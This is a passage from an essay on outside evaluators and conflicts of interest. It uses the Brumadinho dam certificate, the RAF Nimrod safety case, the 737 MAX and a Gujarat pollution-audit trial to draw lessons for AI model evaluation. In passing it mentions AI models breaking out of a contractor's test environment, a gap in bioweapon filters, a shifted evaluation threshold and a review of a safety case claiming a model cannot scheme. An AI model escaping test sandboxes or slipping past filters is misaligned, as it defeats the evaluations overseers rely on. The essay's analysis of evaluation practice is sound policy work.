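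The FDA also makes the final decision on a drug, whereas AI developers normally decide whether to release their own models. When the FDA lost confidence in Study 3014, it could set the study aside and consider other evidence. Someone who distrusts an evaluation in a system card can only complain. The developer might agree, but it would be judging an objection to its own product, as Aventis did in March 2002.

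Inspectors and regulators also have limits. The FDA inspected eight of the 1,800 or so sites in Study 3014, and the head of the responsible division told Senate staff that one or two would be normal. She also called investigating drug companies a "losing game". Having a regulator make the final decision may even make a sponsor less careful, since the sponsor can submit doubtful data and leave the regulator to reject it. Drug regulators can at least learn from reports of patients who fall ill after a drug goes on sale, though witnesses at the hearing said that only about 10% of side effects are reported. An AI regulator would have fewer such reports, and for the worst dangers it would need to act before any arrived.

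## The Brumadinho dam and its stability certificate

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil and killed 270 people, most of them workers at the mine. Victims' families count 272, because two of the dead women were pregnant. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest producers of iron ore. Four months before the collapse, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection firm, had certified the dam as stable.

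In the Ketek trial, a contractor warned its client, which found reasons to dismiss the warning. Vale's first consultant also reported an unfavorable result. A second firm then got almost the same result but signed the dam's stability certificate.

### Why the dam collapsed

The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after a mine separates the ore. Its owners had raised it in stages over 37 years by the upstream method. In this method, each new section of wall stands partly on the waste behind the last one, so the dam's strength depended on the strength of the waste.

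Vale commissioned four engineers to find the technical causes of the collapse, but not to say who was responsible. None had worked for Vale before. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the waste had liquefied. In loose, wet material, the grains carry the load by pressing against one another. If they suddenly shift closer together, the water between them can't escape, so its pressure rises and pushes the grains apart. The material then flows like a heavy liquid. At Brumadinho, the slope gave way in less than 10 seconds, and about three-quarters of the stored waste ran out within five minutes and buried the mine's canteen and offices.

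The panel concluded that a steep slope, poor drainage and heavy, brittle waste had left the dam "marginally stable". It attributed the final collapse to slow movement inside the dam combined with a small loss of strength from heavy rain. It used simulations to rule out the drilling under way on the dam that day as the trigger, but the Barcelona research centre CIMNE identified the drilling as a likely trigger in a 2021 study for Brazil's federal prosecutors. Both the panel and CIMNE attributed the collapse to liquefaction, which a small trigger could set off in a dam this close to failure.

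Vale monitored the dam with instruments that included radar and gauges for movement and water pressure. Robertson and colleagues found that none had detected a significant change, and drone video from a week before the collapse showed no sign of distress. Monitoring could not have given much warning, and the best evidence of danger was a calculation of how much strength the dam had to spare.

### What a safety factor measures

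Engineers express that spare strength as a safety factor, which is the strength of the material divided by the strength needed to hold the slope in place. At 1.0, the slope is about to fail. Engineers calculate one factor for drained conditions, in which water has time to escape, and another for undrained conditions, in which it doesn't. The undrained factor applies to liquefaction.

The minimum that engineers normally expected for an undrained slope like this one was 1.3. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 in its 2018 review.

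| Safety factor | Where it comes from | Loss of strength that would bring the slope to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | The usual minimum | 23% |
| 1.09 | TÜV SÜD's result in 2018 | 8% |
| 1.06 | An earlier consultant's result in 2017 | 6% |
| 1.05 | The minimum TÜV SÜD applied | 5% |

Much of the margin allows for errors in the estimate, because engineers can test the waste at only a limited number of points. If the estimated strength has a standard error of 10%, a slope rated at 1.09 has about a one-in-five chance of a true factor below 1, compared with about one in a hundred for a slope rated at 1.3. The Brumadinho dam was still standing in 2018, so its true factor must have been above 1, but nobody could be confident that it was far above.

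### How 1.09 became a pass

TÜV SÜD's engineers applied a minimum safety factor of 1.05 from the academic literature, so the dam passed with 1.09. They also advised Vale to avoid disturbances that might set off liquefaction, such as blasting near the dam.

A slope that nobody disturbs does need less strength in reserve, but this approach works only if the engineers can list every possible disturbance and the owner can prevent them all. Vale could ban blasting, but it couldn't prevent rain or the slow movement inside the dam, the two causes the panel later identified.

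Brazilian rules at the time left the minimum safety factor for undrained conditions to the engineer's judgement. TÜV SÜD's defence relies heavily on this, because it means that choosing 1.05 did not plainly break the rules. But outside experts convened by Vale had recommended 1.3 in November 2017, and TÜV SÜD's engineers had been working with that figure shortly before they signed.

AI developers face a similar temptation to change a threshold when a result lands on the wrong side of it, as Claude Opus 4.6's score did on one of Anthropic's research tests. Anthropic published both the score and the threshold, so readers could judge its decision. The people who ate in the canteen below the dam had only a declaration that it was stable. An evaluator can guard against this temptation by writing down the threshold before running the test and publishing the original alongside any replacement.

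### Replacing an evaluator who gives an unwelcome answer

The earlier result of 1.06 came from Potamos, a Brazilian engineering consultancy. Potamos would not accept a factor below 1.3, and Vale gave the dam's next safety review to TÜV SÜD, which had been consulting on Vale's dams with Potamos.

The two firms' results differed by less than 3%, but Vale's consultants disagreed about whether the result was good enough, so a third or fourth calculation would probably not have helped. Rating shopping in the mortgage market, by contrast, exploited differences between the agencies' estimates.

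Emails Brazilian investigators obtained show that TÜV SÜD's staff understood the problem. In May 2018, one of its engineers wrote that the dam would probably not reach a safety factor of 1.3. Strictly speaking, he said, the firm could not then sign the declaration, and without it all work at the mine would have to stop at once. He expected Vale to pressure the firm, "as always", and ask whether it would sign.

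The same engineer later told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, and that he took this as a threat to the firm's contract. He faces prosecution himself, so he has a reason to emphasise the pressure on him. The email is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone died, but it shows only what he expected Vale to do.

TÜV SÜD had more to lose than the fee for one review, because it also did consulting work for Vale, including risk calculations and studies of liquefaction. Prosecutors allege that Vale rewarded firms that cooperated and punished those that didn't. A ban on selling other services to the same client, like the one Kalkar and colleagues favour for AI evaluators, would have removed part of this conflict of interest, but not the fear of being dropped as Potamos was.

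Clients sometimes have good reasons to change evaluators, such as cost or poor work, but outsiders can rarely tell why they did. US securities rules are a useful model. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The former auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account.

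AI developers could do the same in their system cards by naming any evaluator that tested the previous model but not the new one, and letting that evaluator add a sentence about why. This would take almost no effort, and it would make it harder for developers to quietly drop an evaluator for being too strict.

### What Vale's own engineers knew

Doubts about the dam long predated the 2018 certificate. Robertson and colleagues found that designers had calculated safety factors below what they considered ideal for a stage built in 1995, when water was already seeping from the dam's face. The designers of the 2000 stage also reported factors lower than required, but those of the 2003 stage considered their results acceptable. The panel attributes some of the changes in these figures to different assumptions about the strength of the waste.

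Vale bought the mine's previous owner in 2001, so it did not make the earliest of these decisions. But a committee appointed by Vale's board and led by a former Supreme Court judge concluded in 2020 that the company had held information about the dam's fragile condition since 2003.

In February 2019, Reuters reported on an internal Vale document from October 2018. The document put the dam's chance of failing at 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the highest risk the company's policy allowed, and estimated that a collapse could kill more than 100 people. Vale replied that no report or study it knew of had warned of an imminent collapse.

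Vale had also tried to make the dam safer. It stopped adding waste in 2016 and began installing deep drains in early 2018 to lower the water level. It installed 14, then gave up after an incident at the fifteenth. The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* adds that Brazil's mining agency found Vale had withheld information from it that could have prevented the disaster.

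Vale's engineers could judge the dam without the certificate. They knew its safety factors were low, they understood what liquefaction would do, and their own figures put the risk above the company's limit. The certificate helped defend the decision to keep the mine running while they worked on the dam, because it satisfied the regulator and put another firm's signature on the claim that the dam was stable.

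They may still have believed that the dam would hold, since a 1 in 5,000 chance of failure is small and the dam had stood for decades. But that doesn't explain why so many people still worked directly below it. Vale could have moved the canteen and offices without closing the mine or settling the dispute over the right safety factor.

Senior managers may have been in a different position. After the collapse, Vale's chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, said in a television interview that he was not a mining technician and had followed the technicians' advice. If that is accurate, the company's leaders did rely on the certificate in place of their own judgement, as Citigroup's had relied on triple-A ratings. Prosecutors dispute his account and have charged him along with the engineers.

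Both explanations can be true of one company, and they need different remedies. Hiring more experts would have done little for engineers who already knew about the problem. It would have helped more to give the executives a single page with the safety factor of 1.09, the usual minimum of 1.3 and the reason for the difference. An AI developer's leaders could ask for a similar page whenever a model passes a test only because someone has changed the threshold.

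### The court cases

No court has yet convicted anyone over the deaths. Prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020. CIM Magazine's *An unhappy anniversary* reports that 11 were current or former Vale employees, including Schvartsman, and five were from TÜV SÜD. The case later moved to the federal courts, and the trial began in February 2026.

Costa (2026) reports in *Brumadinho* that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Schvartsman in early June. On 16 June, the same panel of judges was due to begin hearing requests to end the prosecution from four other defendants (one Vale engineer and three TÜV SÜD engineers).

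In 2021, Vale agreed to a civil settlement of 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors. The US SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. The complaint, as quoted in NYU Law's database of cases, alleged that Vale had knowingly used unreliable laboratory data and concealed important information from its auditors. If the auditors received bad data, some of the blame for the certificates would shift from them to Vale.

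Vale denied the allegations and said it would defend itself vigorously, as Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reported. It settled in March 2023 for $55.9 million, so no court tested the SEC's evidence.

About 1,500 survivors, relatives and others affected by the collapse are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for around €600 million. They argue that if the firm had refused to sign, the authorities would have evacuated the area and workers would have stayed out of the mine. TÜV SÜD has said its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026) reports that the court is considering whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil.

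Three engineers were due to testify in December 2026. According to the claimants' lawyer, quoted in *Unfall* (Knauth, 2026), Brazilian staff had doubts about the dam and gave a presentation to a German engineer, and the decision to certify it came immediately afterwards. The first witness, a Brazilian engineer, said staff had seen the German as something like a superior. If the court accepts this account, TÜV SÜD's head office will find it harder to blame its subsidiary alone.

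Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for suspected negligent homicide since 2019. *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint, says that prosecutors have not decided whether to charge him and that the time limit expires in January 2029.

### New rules for independent review

Brazil banned upstream dams in 2019 and ordered owners to dismantle the ones they had. The mining agency also set a minimum undrained safety factor of 1.3, so an engineer can no longer pass a dam like this one by choosing a lower threshold. Mine owners still generally hire the firms that certify their dams. But under agreements with prosecutors in Minas Gerais, Vale has had to pay for outside auditors who report to the prosecutors, which makes unfavorable findings much harder to hide.

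The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020, goes further on who does the reviewing. The mining industry's international council, the UN Environment Programme and a network of investors developed it together. Its main requirements on review are:

- An independent board must review the dams whose failure would do the most harm, and its members must state in writing that they follow good practice on avoiding conflicts of interest.
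- A separate safety review of those dams must take place at least every five years, and the same contractor can't do two in a row.
- A named executive who answers directly to the chief executive must be accountable for the safety of the dams.
- A company that changes the engineer responsible for a dam's design must have a detailed plan for handing over data and knowledge.

The standard is voluntary, though members of the industry council, including Vale, have committed to follow it. The mining company still chooses and pays the reviewers. The ban on consecutive reviews removes a contractor's reason to soften its findings to win the next review, although the contractor may still want other work from the same client. But rotation also gives a company a routine excuse for replacing a firm like Potamos. The next reviewer and the company's board therefore need to see the outgoing reviewer's calculations,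 including any the company disagreed with.

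## The RAF Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a safety case for its Nimrods, but the case missed the danger that destroyed this aircraft. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose.

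Unlike Vale's engineers at Brumadinho, who knew how weak their dam was, the MOD team in charge of the Nimrod did not know how dangerous its aircraft was, because it had paid a contractor to find out and then failed to read the results carefully. The case therefore bears more directly than the others on whether outsourcing weakens a client's own judgement. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss of a Nimrod at the Defence Secretary's request. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report, criticised the contractor, the independent adviser and the MOD.

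### A danger that had existed for decades

A duct carried hot air from the Nimrod's engines through a bay low in the fuselage, beside a fuel tank. The duct could reach about 400 degrees. In the review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

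The manufacturer had created this danger in three stages. It fitted the duct in about 1969, added more hot-air equipment in about 1979, and made the refuelling system permanent in about 1989. The manufacturer was part of BAE Systems by 2001, when work on the safety case began. The MOD hired BAE to write the safety case, so the company was looking for faults in its predecessors' designs.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fleet with a 10% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular fault still has about a 4% chance of going 30 years without such a loss (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). A fleet with a risk of a few per cent a year could easily do so. The permanent refuelling system had also existed for only about half of those years, and the RAF had flown the aircraft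 much harder since the late 1990s.

### Who wrote, checked and accepted the safety case

BAE did the first two phases of the safety case, identifying the hazards and assessing them. The MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, did the third, dealing with the hazards that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the team's independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

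BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown the risk to be under control, and 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, BAE offered only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says the sign-off happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

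Either the MOD, as client, or QinetiQ, as adviser, could have discovered the gaps by reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The MOD team did not read them carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge with too little supervision, and it never properly appointed a safety adviser to audit the result.

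The open hazards then went back to the MOD team, which had to judge them itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced", which overstates the contractors' role. BAE failed to assess the fatal hazard, but the MOD's own staff made the last wrong judgement about it. This is stronger evidence of weak in-house judgement than a failure to read a report would be, because the team considered the hazard and misjudged it.

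### What each organisation left to the others

| Organisation | Its job | What it seems to have relied on |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | The aircraft's record, and the MOD to deal with what was left |
| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | BAE's knowledge of its own aircraft |
| MOD project team | Manage the work, accept it and settle the open hazards | BAE to have finished and QinetiQ to have checked |

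Some of this is inference from who signed what. But Haddon-Cave confirmed the central point in a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. He said the MOD had assumed it could relax once it had given the job to the original manufacturer.

Extra signatures can make this worse. Suppose three organisations each have an independent 70% chance of catching an error. The chance that all three miss it is less than 3% (0.3^3 ≈ 0.03). If each one relaxes because the others are checking, and its chance of catching the error falls to 20%, the chance that all three miss it rises to about half (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). A single careful reader, with a 30% chance of missing the error, is then more likely to catch it than the three careless ones together. AI developers that cite several outside evaluators in a system card could have the same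 problem, particularly if each evaluator tested only part of the question.

None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base, RAF Kinloss, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They would have known about fuel leaks that BAE's staff could not see from an office. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be the engineers who run its training and monitoring systems and the staff who use its unreleased models every day.

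### Responses to the review

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, five from the MOD, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised to the families and accepted that pursuing savings had damaged the focus on safety, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures*.

BAE first said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures and apologised unreservedly.

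BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, sounded less contrite two weeks later. When a member of the public asked him about the findings, he replied that the review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by Campaign Against Arms Trade, a long-standing critic of the company. In BAE's favour, the father of one of the dead airmen said the company had recommended fitting fire detection systems to the fleet two years before the accident.

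Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write future safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also wanted shorter documents, because contractors had been padding them to justify their invoices. At an earlier inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector had said that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and executives had said they were surprised by how much their own employees could contribute.

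The MOD accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. Haddon-Cave welcomed this in his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*. He had also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would stop assuming that the system was safe. The MOD considered and rejected that idea, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

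### Budget cuts and reorganisation

Outsourcing was only one of the causes. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, describes years of savings and reorganisation at the MOD that began with a defence review in 1998. The part of the MOD that supported the Nimrod had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the aircraft. The MOD also abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits.

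The officer who led the Nimrod team said he felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed a layer of senior officers above him from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Haddon-Cave thought the pressure on him partly explained his failures but did not excuse them.

In 1998, before most of this began, an internal review team warned the MOD that the Nimrod force was short of people, was losing experience and had too few serviceable aircraft. The team called for highly attentive management. Officials dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

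The Nimrod's replacement was also late. If it had arrived on time, the aircraft that exploded would probably have left service before September 2006. The original design flaws predated all the outsourcing. An in-house team under the same pressure might also have written a poor safety case, particularly if its members shared the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

The cuts and the outsourcing are hard to separate because the same drive for savings led to both. Moving work from uniformed staff to industry was one of three changes that the 1998 review had accelerated. The cuts then left fewer people who could supervise the contractors.

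### How a client loses the ability to challenge

Haddon-Cave's harshest phrase about the MOD team was that it had "outsourced its thinking". In his 2013 speech, he warned that outsourcing can corrode an organisation's skills, culture and memory, and that giving up control over decisions may be irreversible. The Nimrod case suggests how this happens:

1. The client gives the work to a contractor and its own staff stop practising it. At the MOD, some of the expertise left along with the work. QinetiQ had been part of the ministry's own research agency until 2001.
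2. The remaining staff manage contracts, and their superiors judge them on cost and deadlines. A former senior RAF officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to advance.
3. Supervising the contractor looks like administration, so the client gives it to someone junior.
4. Nobody at the client has the time or confidence to question the contractor's reports. The client hires a second company to check the first, and takes its signature as proof that the work is sound.
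5. The client raises few objections, so its managers see no need for more experts. When the contractor returns a hard question unanswered, nobody is able to answer it well.

The evidence is weakest for the first step. The review lists a dilution of aircraft engineering skills among the changes at the MOD, but it doesn't measure those skills before and after the outsourcing. The dilution is the decline in absorptive capacity that economic theory predicts, though the cuts could have caused it even without a contractor.

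It also took no special skill to notice that 40% of the hazards were still open, but someone had to read the reports. A client can therefore reach the fourth step during a single contract, while it still employs good engineers. Anthropic had capable security staff when its models broke out of Irregular's tests, but they had not checked the contractor's machines. An AI developer should worry about this sooner than about a slow loss of talent, because it can happen in the weeks before a launch.

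### The intelligent customer in nuclear power

Haddon-Cave blamed the MOD team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer" at any stage. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an analysis by a former specialist at Britain's safety regulator, quotes him calling the team's monitoring of BAE the "antonym of intelligent". In the nuclear industry, inspectors assess whether an organisation is an intelligent customer.

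*Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) sets out what the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) looks for in a licensee, the company with permission to run a nuclear site. A licensee may use contractors but remains responsible for safety. It should know why it needs the contractor, specify the work, supervise it, and review the results technically before and after using them. The whole organisation must have this capability, not just one employee.

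The licensee must keep its own people who understand the site's hazards, its safety case and the plant's operating limits. It also needs a design authority, a group that knows how the plant works and why its designers made the choices they did. ONR has a separate guide for inspectors on this group and the design knowledge it needs. The original designer can still do detailed work for the licensee, but the licensee must be able to judge that work. The MOD lacked this independence from BAE.

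The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that sets nuclear safety standards, has similar requirements. Senior managers must decide which competences to keep in-house and which they can obtain from outside. They must keep leadership, the ability to maintain a strong safety culture, and enough expertise to understand the technical, human and organisational sides of the plant. The IAEA sometimes uses the term "informed customer" for the same idea.

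In Britain, inspectors can check a company's claims against its nuclear baseline, a record of the structure, staff and skills it needs to operate safely. The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, includes steps for defining a company's nuclear activities and separating core from outsourced capability. An inspector can compare the baseline with the people in post, look for skills that only one person has, and follow a contract from its specification to the client's acceptance of the work.

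A nuclear site licence also requires the company to assess how a reorganisation could affect safety before carrying it out, and ONR can order it to halt the change. Such a requirement could have helped with the Nimrod, because the MOD had not fully assessed how its 20% savings target would affect airworthiness. But serious nuclear accidents are too rare to prove that the system works, and a baseline could become another document that nobody uses.

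### What an AI developer would have to keep

An AI developer could apply the same tests to each danger for which it uses outside evaluators:

| What the developer keeps | How someone could check |
|---|---|
| People who can explain how a capability could cause harm and which test result would worry them | They write a specification before seeing the contractor's proposal |
| People who know how the company trained the model and where each safeguard runs | They list every route to the model, and someone tests a sample |
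| Engineers who can run part of the evaluation themselves | They repeat some of the contractor's runs and explain any differences |
| Reviewers who can reject a contractor's report | The company's records show reports it sent back, and why |
| Someone with the authority to delay a launch while a question remains open | The records show how often this has happened |

Knowledge of training and safeguards is the hardest to buy, because outsiders see little of either. For instance, an evaluator who tested only Anthropic's public product could not have found the gap in its bioweapon filters. At least two people should be able to do each of these jobs, so that the work can continue if one of them resigns.

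A developer could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a report with a serious flaw planted in it, such as a summary that omits several unfinished tests. If the reviewers approve it, the developer learns that it can't rely on their approval of real reports. This would cost far less than running every evaluation twice.

Some developers can't meet this standard for every subject, because the knowledge is classified or they are too small to employ the specialists. In those cases, it would be more honest for them to name the outside body whose judgement they rely on than to present its conclusion as their own. They would still need someone who could say exactly what that body had tested and which questions were still open.

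AI developers have started to write their own safety cases, which have some of the weaknesses that Haddon-Cave found in military ones. Feakins and colleagues argue that, once a model is finished, these documents mostly try to show that tests have found no danger. Aircraft engineers also have to show that they made safe choices throughout the design. An AI safety case that starts at deployment could become what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", a document that reassures people without reducing any risk.

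An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was incapable of scheming, found several such gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case's purpose was unclear, its main claim was not specific enough, and it offered no assurance about the organisation around the model. The reviewers also cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in 2024 as a counterexample to the safety case's claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

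They judged the document by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is demanding for research. But the Nimrod safety case most needed a search for counterexamples like theirs. BAE's staff and the MOD set out to document that the aircraft was safe, and nobody had the job of arguing that it wasn't.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Nimrod case a client gave work to a contractor, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX's regulator gave work to the company it was regulating. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

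The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, who acted for the FAA but were paid by Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. Some of these employees knew of problems and did not tell the agency. Boeing had also made the MCAS software much more powerful during development. Important FAA officials did not know this, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

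The FAA therefore lost some of its understanding of the aircraft as well as control over its certification. An international panel of aviation regulators had similarly found in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers and a lack of openness by its managers. Delegation alone did not cause the crashes, and the FAA could hardly have understood what Boeing concealed from it.

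Boeing, unlike the MOD, had kept its engineers and still made a fatal mistake. In-house expertise helps a company recognise danger, but someone outside the company also needs to know enough to disagree with it. In December 2020, Congress limited the FAA's power to delegate. A government that relies on AI developers to explain their own models could end up in the FAA's position. AISI, by contrast, could support OpenAI's Critical rating from its own measurements because it had built Zero Energy and run the models itself.

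## A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Brumadinho and the Nimrod were single disasters, and most studies of credit ratings compare agencies or industries that differ in more than who pays. An experiment can better isolate the effect of who chooses and pays evaluators by changing the rules for some evaluators and not others. Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists ran one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they found that auditors reported much more truthfully under a system in which factories neither chose nor paid them.

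### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under the normal system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, much as issuers pay rating agencies. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

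The rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the work at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and did little more than formally review them.

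The three-year limit resembles the tailings dam standard's rule against consecutive reviews. It was not enough in Gujarat because factories still picked their next auditor.

### What the trial changed

The sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were small enough for the study and had to submit audits. The researchers kept 240 under the normal system and chose 233 at random for a new one with four changes:

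- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

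To compare the two systems, the researchers also needed true readings from factories that still chose their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of factories in both groups and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at 408 of the factories.

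### Reported and true pollution

The table gives approximate results for all pollutants together at the end of the second year. The last row is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, so that different pollutants can be combined.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
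| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' average error, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. According to the paper's introduction, auditors under the new system reported pollution "50% to 70% higher", but that range matches the share of underreporting that the reforms removed. The pollution readings themselves rose by less.

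Under the normal system, the auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For fine particles in smoke, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one just inside the limit, since the factory passes and the reading isn't implausibly low. The new system reduced this clustering, but auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

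Duflo and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from better auditors joining the new system. They looked at audit firms that worked under both systems, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. Selecting more honest auditors can't explain that difference, because the firms were the same. The comparison with repeat measurements is less certain for these firms alone, because the sample is much smaller.

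### Why the factories polluted less

Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average at factories under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives the overall reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

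The average reduction depends heavily on the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because the factories with extreme readings had long records of violations.

The regulator's approach to enforcement explains the pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest auditing therefore reduced pollution only where the regulator was ready to act on the reports. The worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate audit, while a factory slightly over the limit could carry on much as before.

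### Which reform made the difference?

The factories under the new system got all four reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, which is too few per group for reliable estimates.

Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every factory under the new system got it at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the jump. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at factories that had hired them directly, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Higher income alone is an unlikely explanation, since audit firms working under both systems had the extra money whichever system they were working under.

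Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If auditors are well paid but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and invent the readings. If the factory still chooses its auditor, one who passes the checks may lose business to a more lenient one. Random assignment won't produce good measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost. Someone who copied only the central payment could not count on getting the same results as the trial.

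### Vehicle tests in New York

A much larger but non-experimental study examined what happens when customers choose the tester and the price is fixed. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and sets the fee, which was then about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage that passes a polluting car may keep a customer who spends far more than that on repairs.

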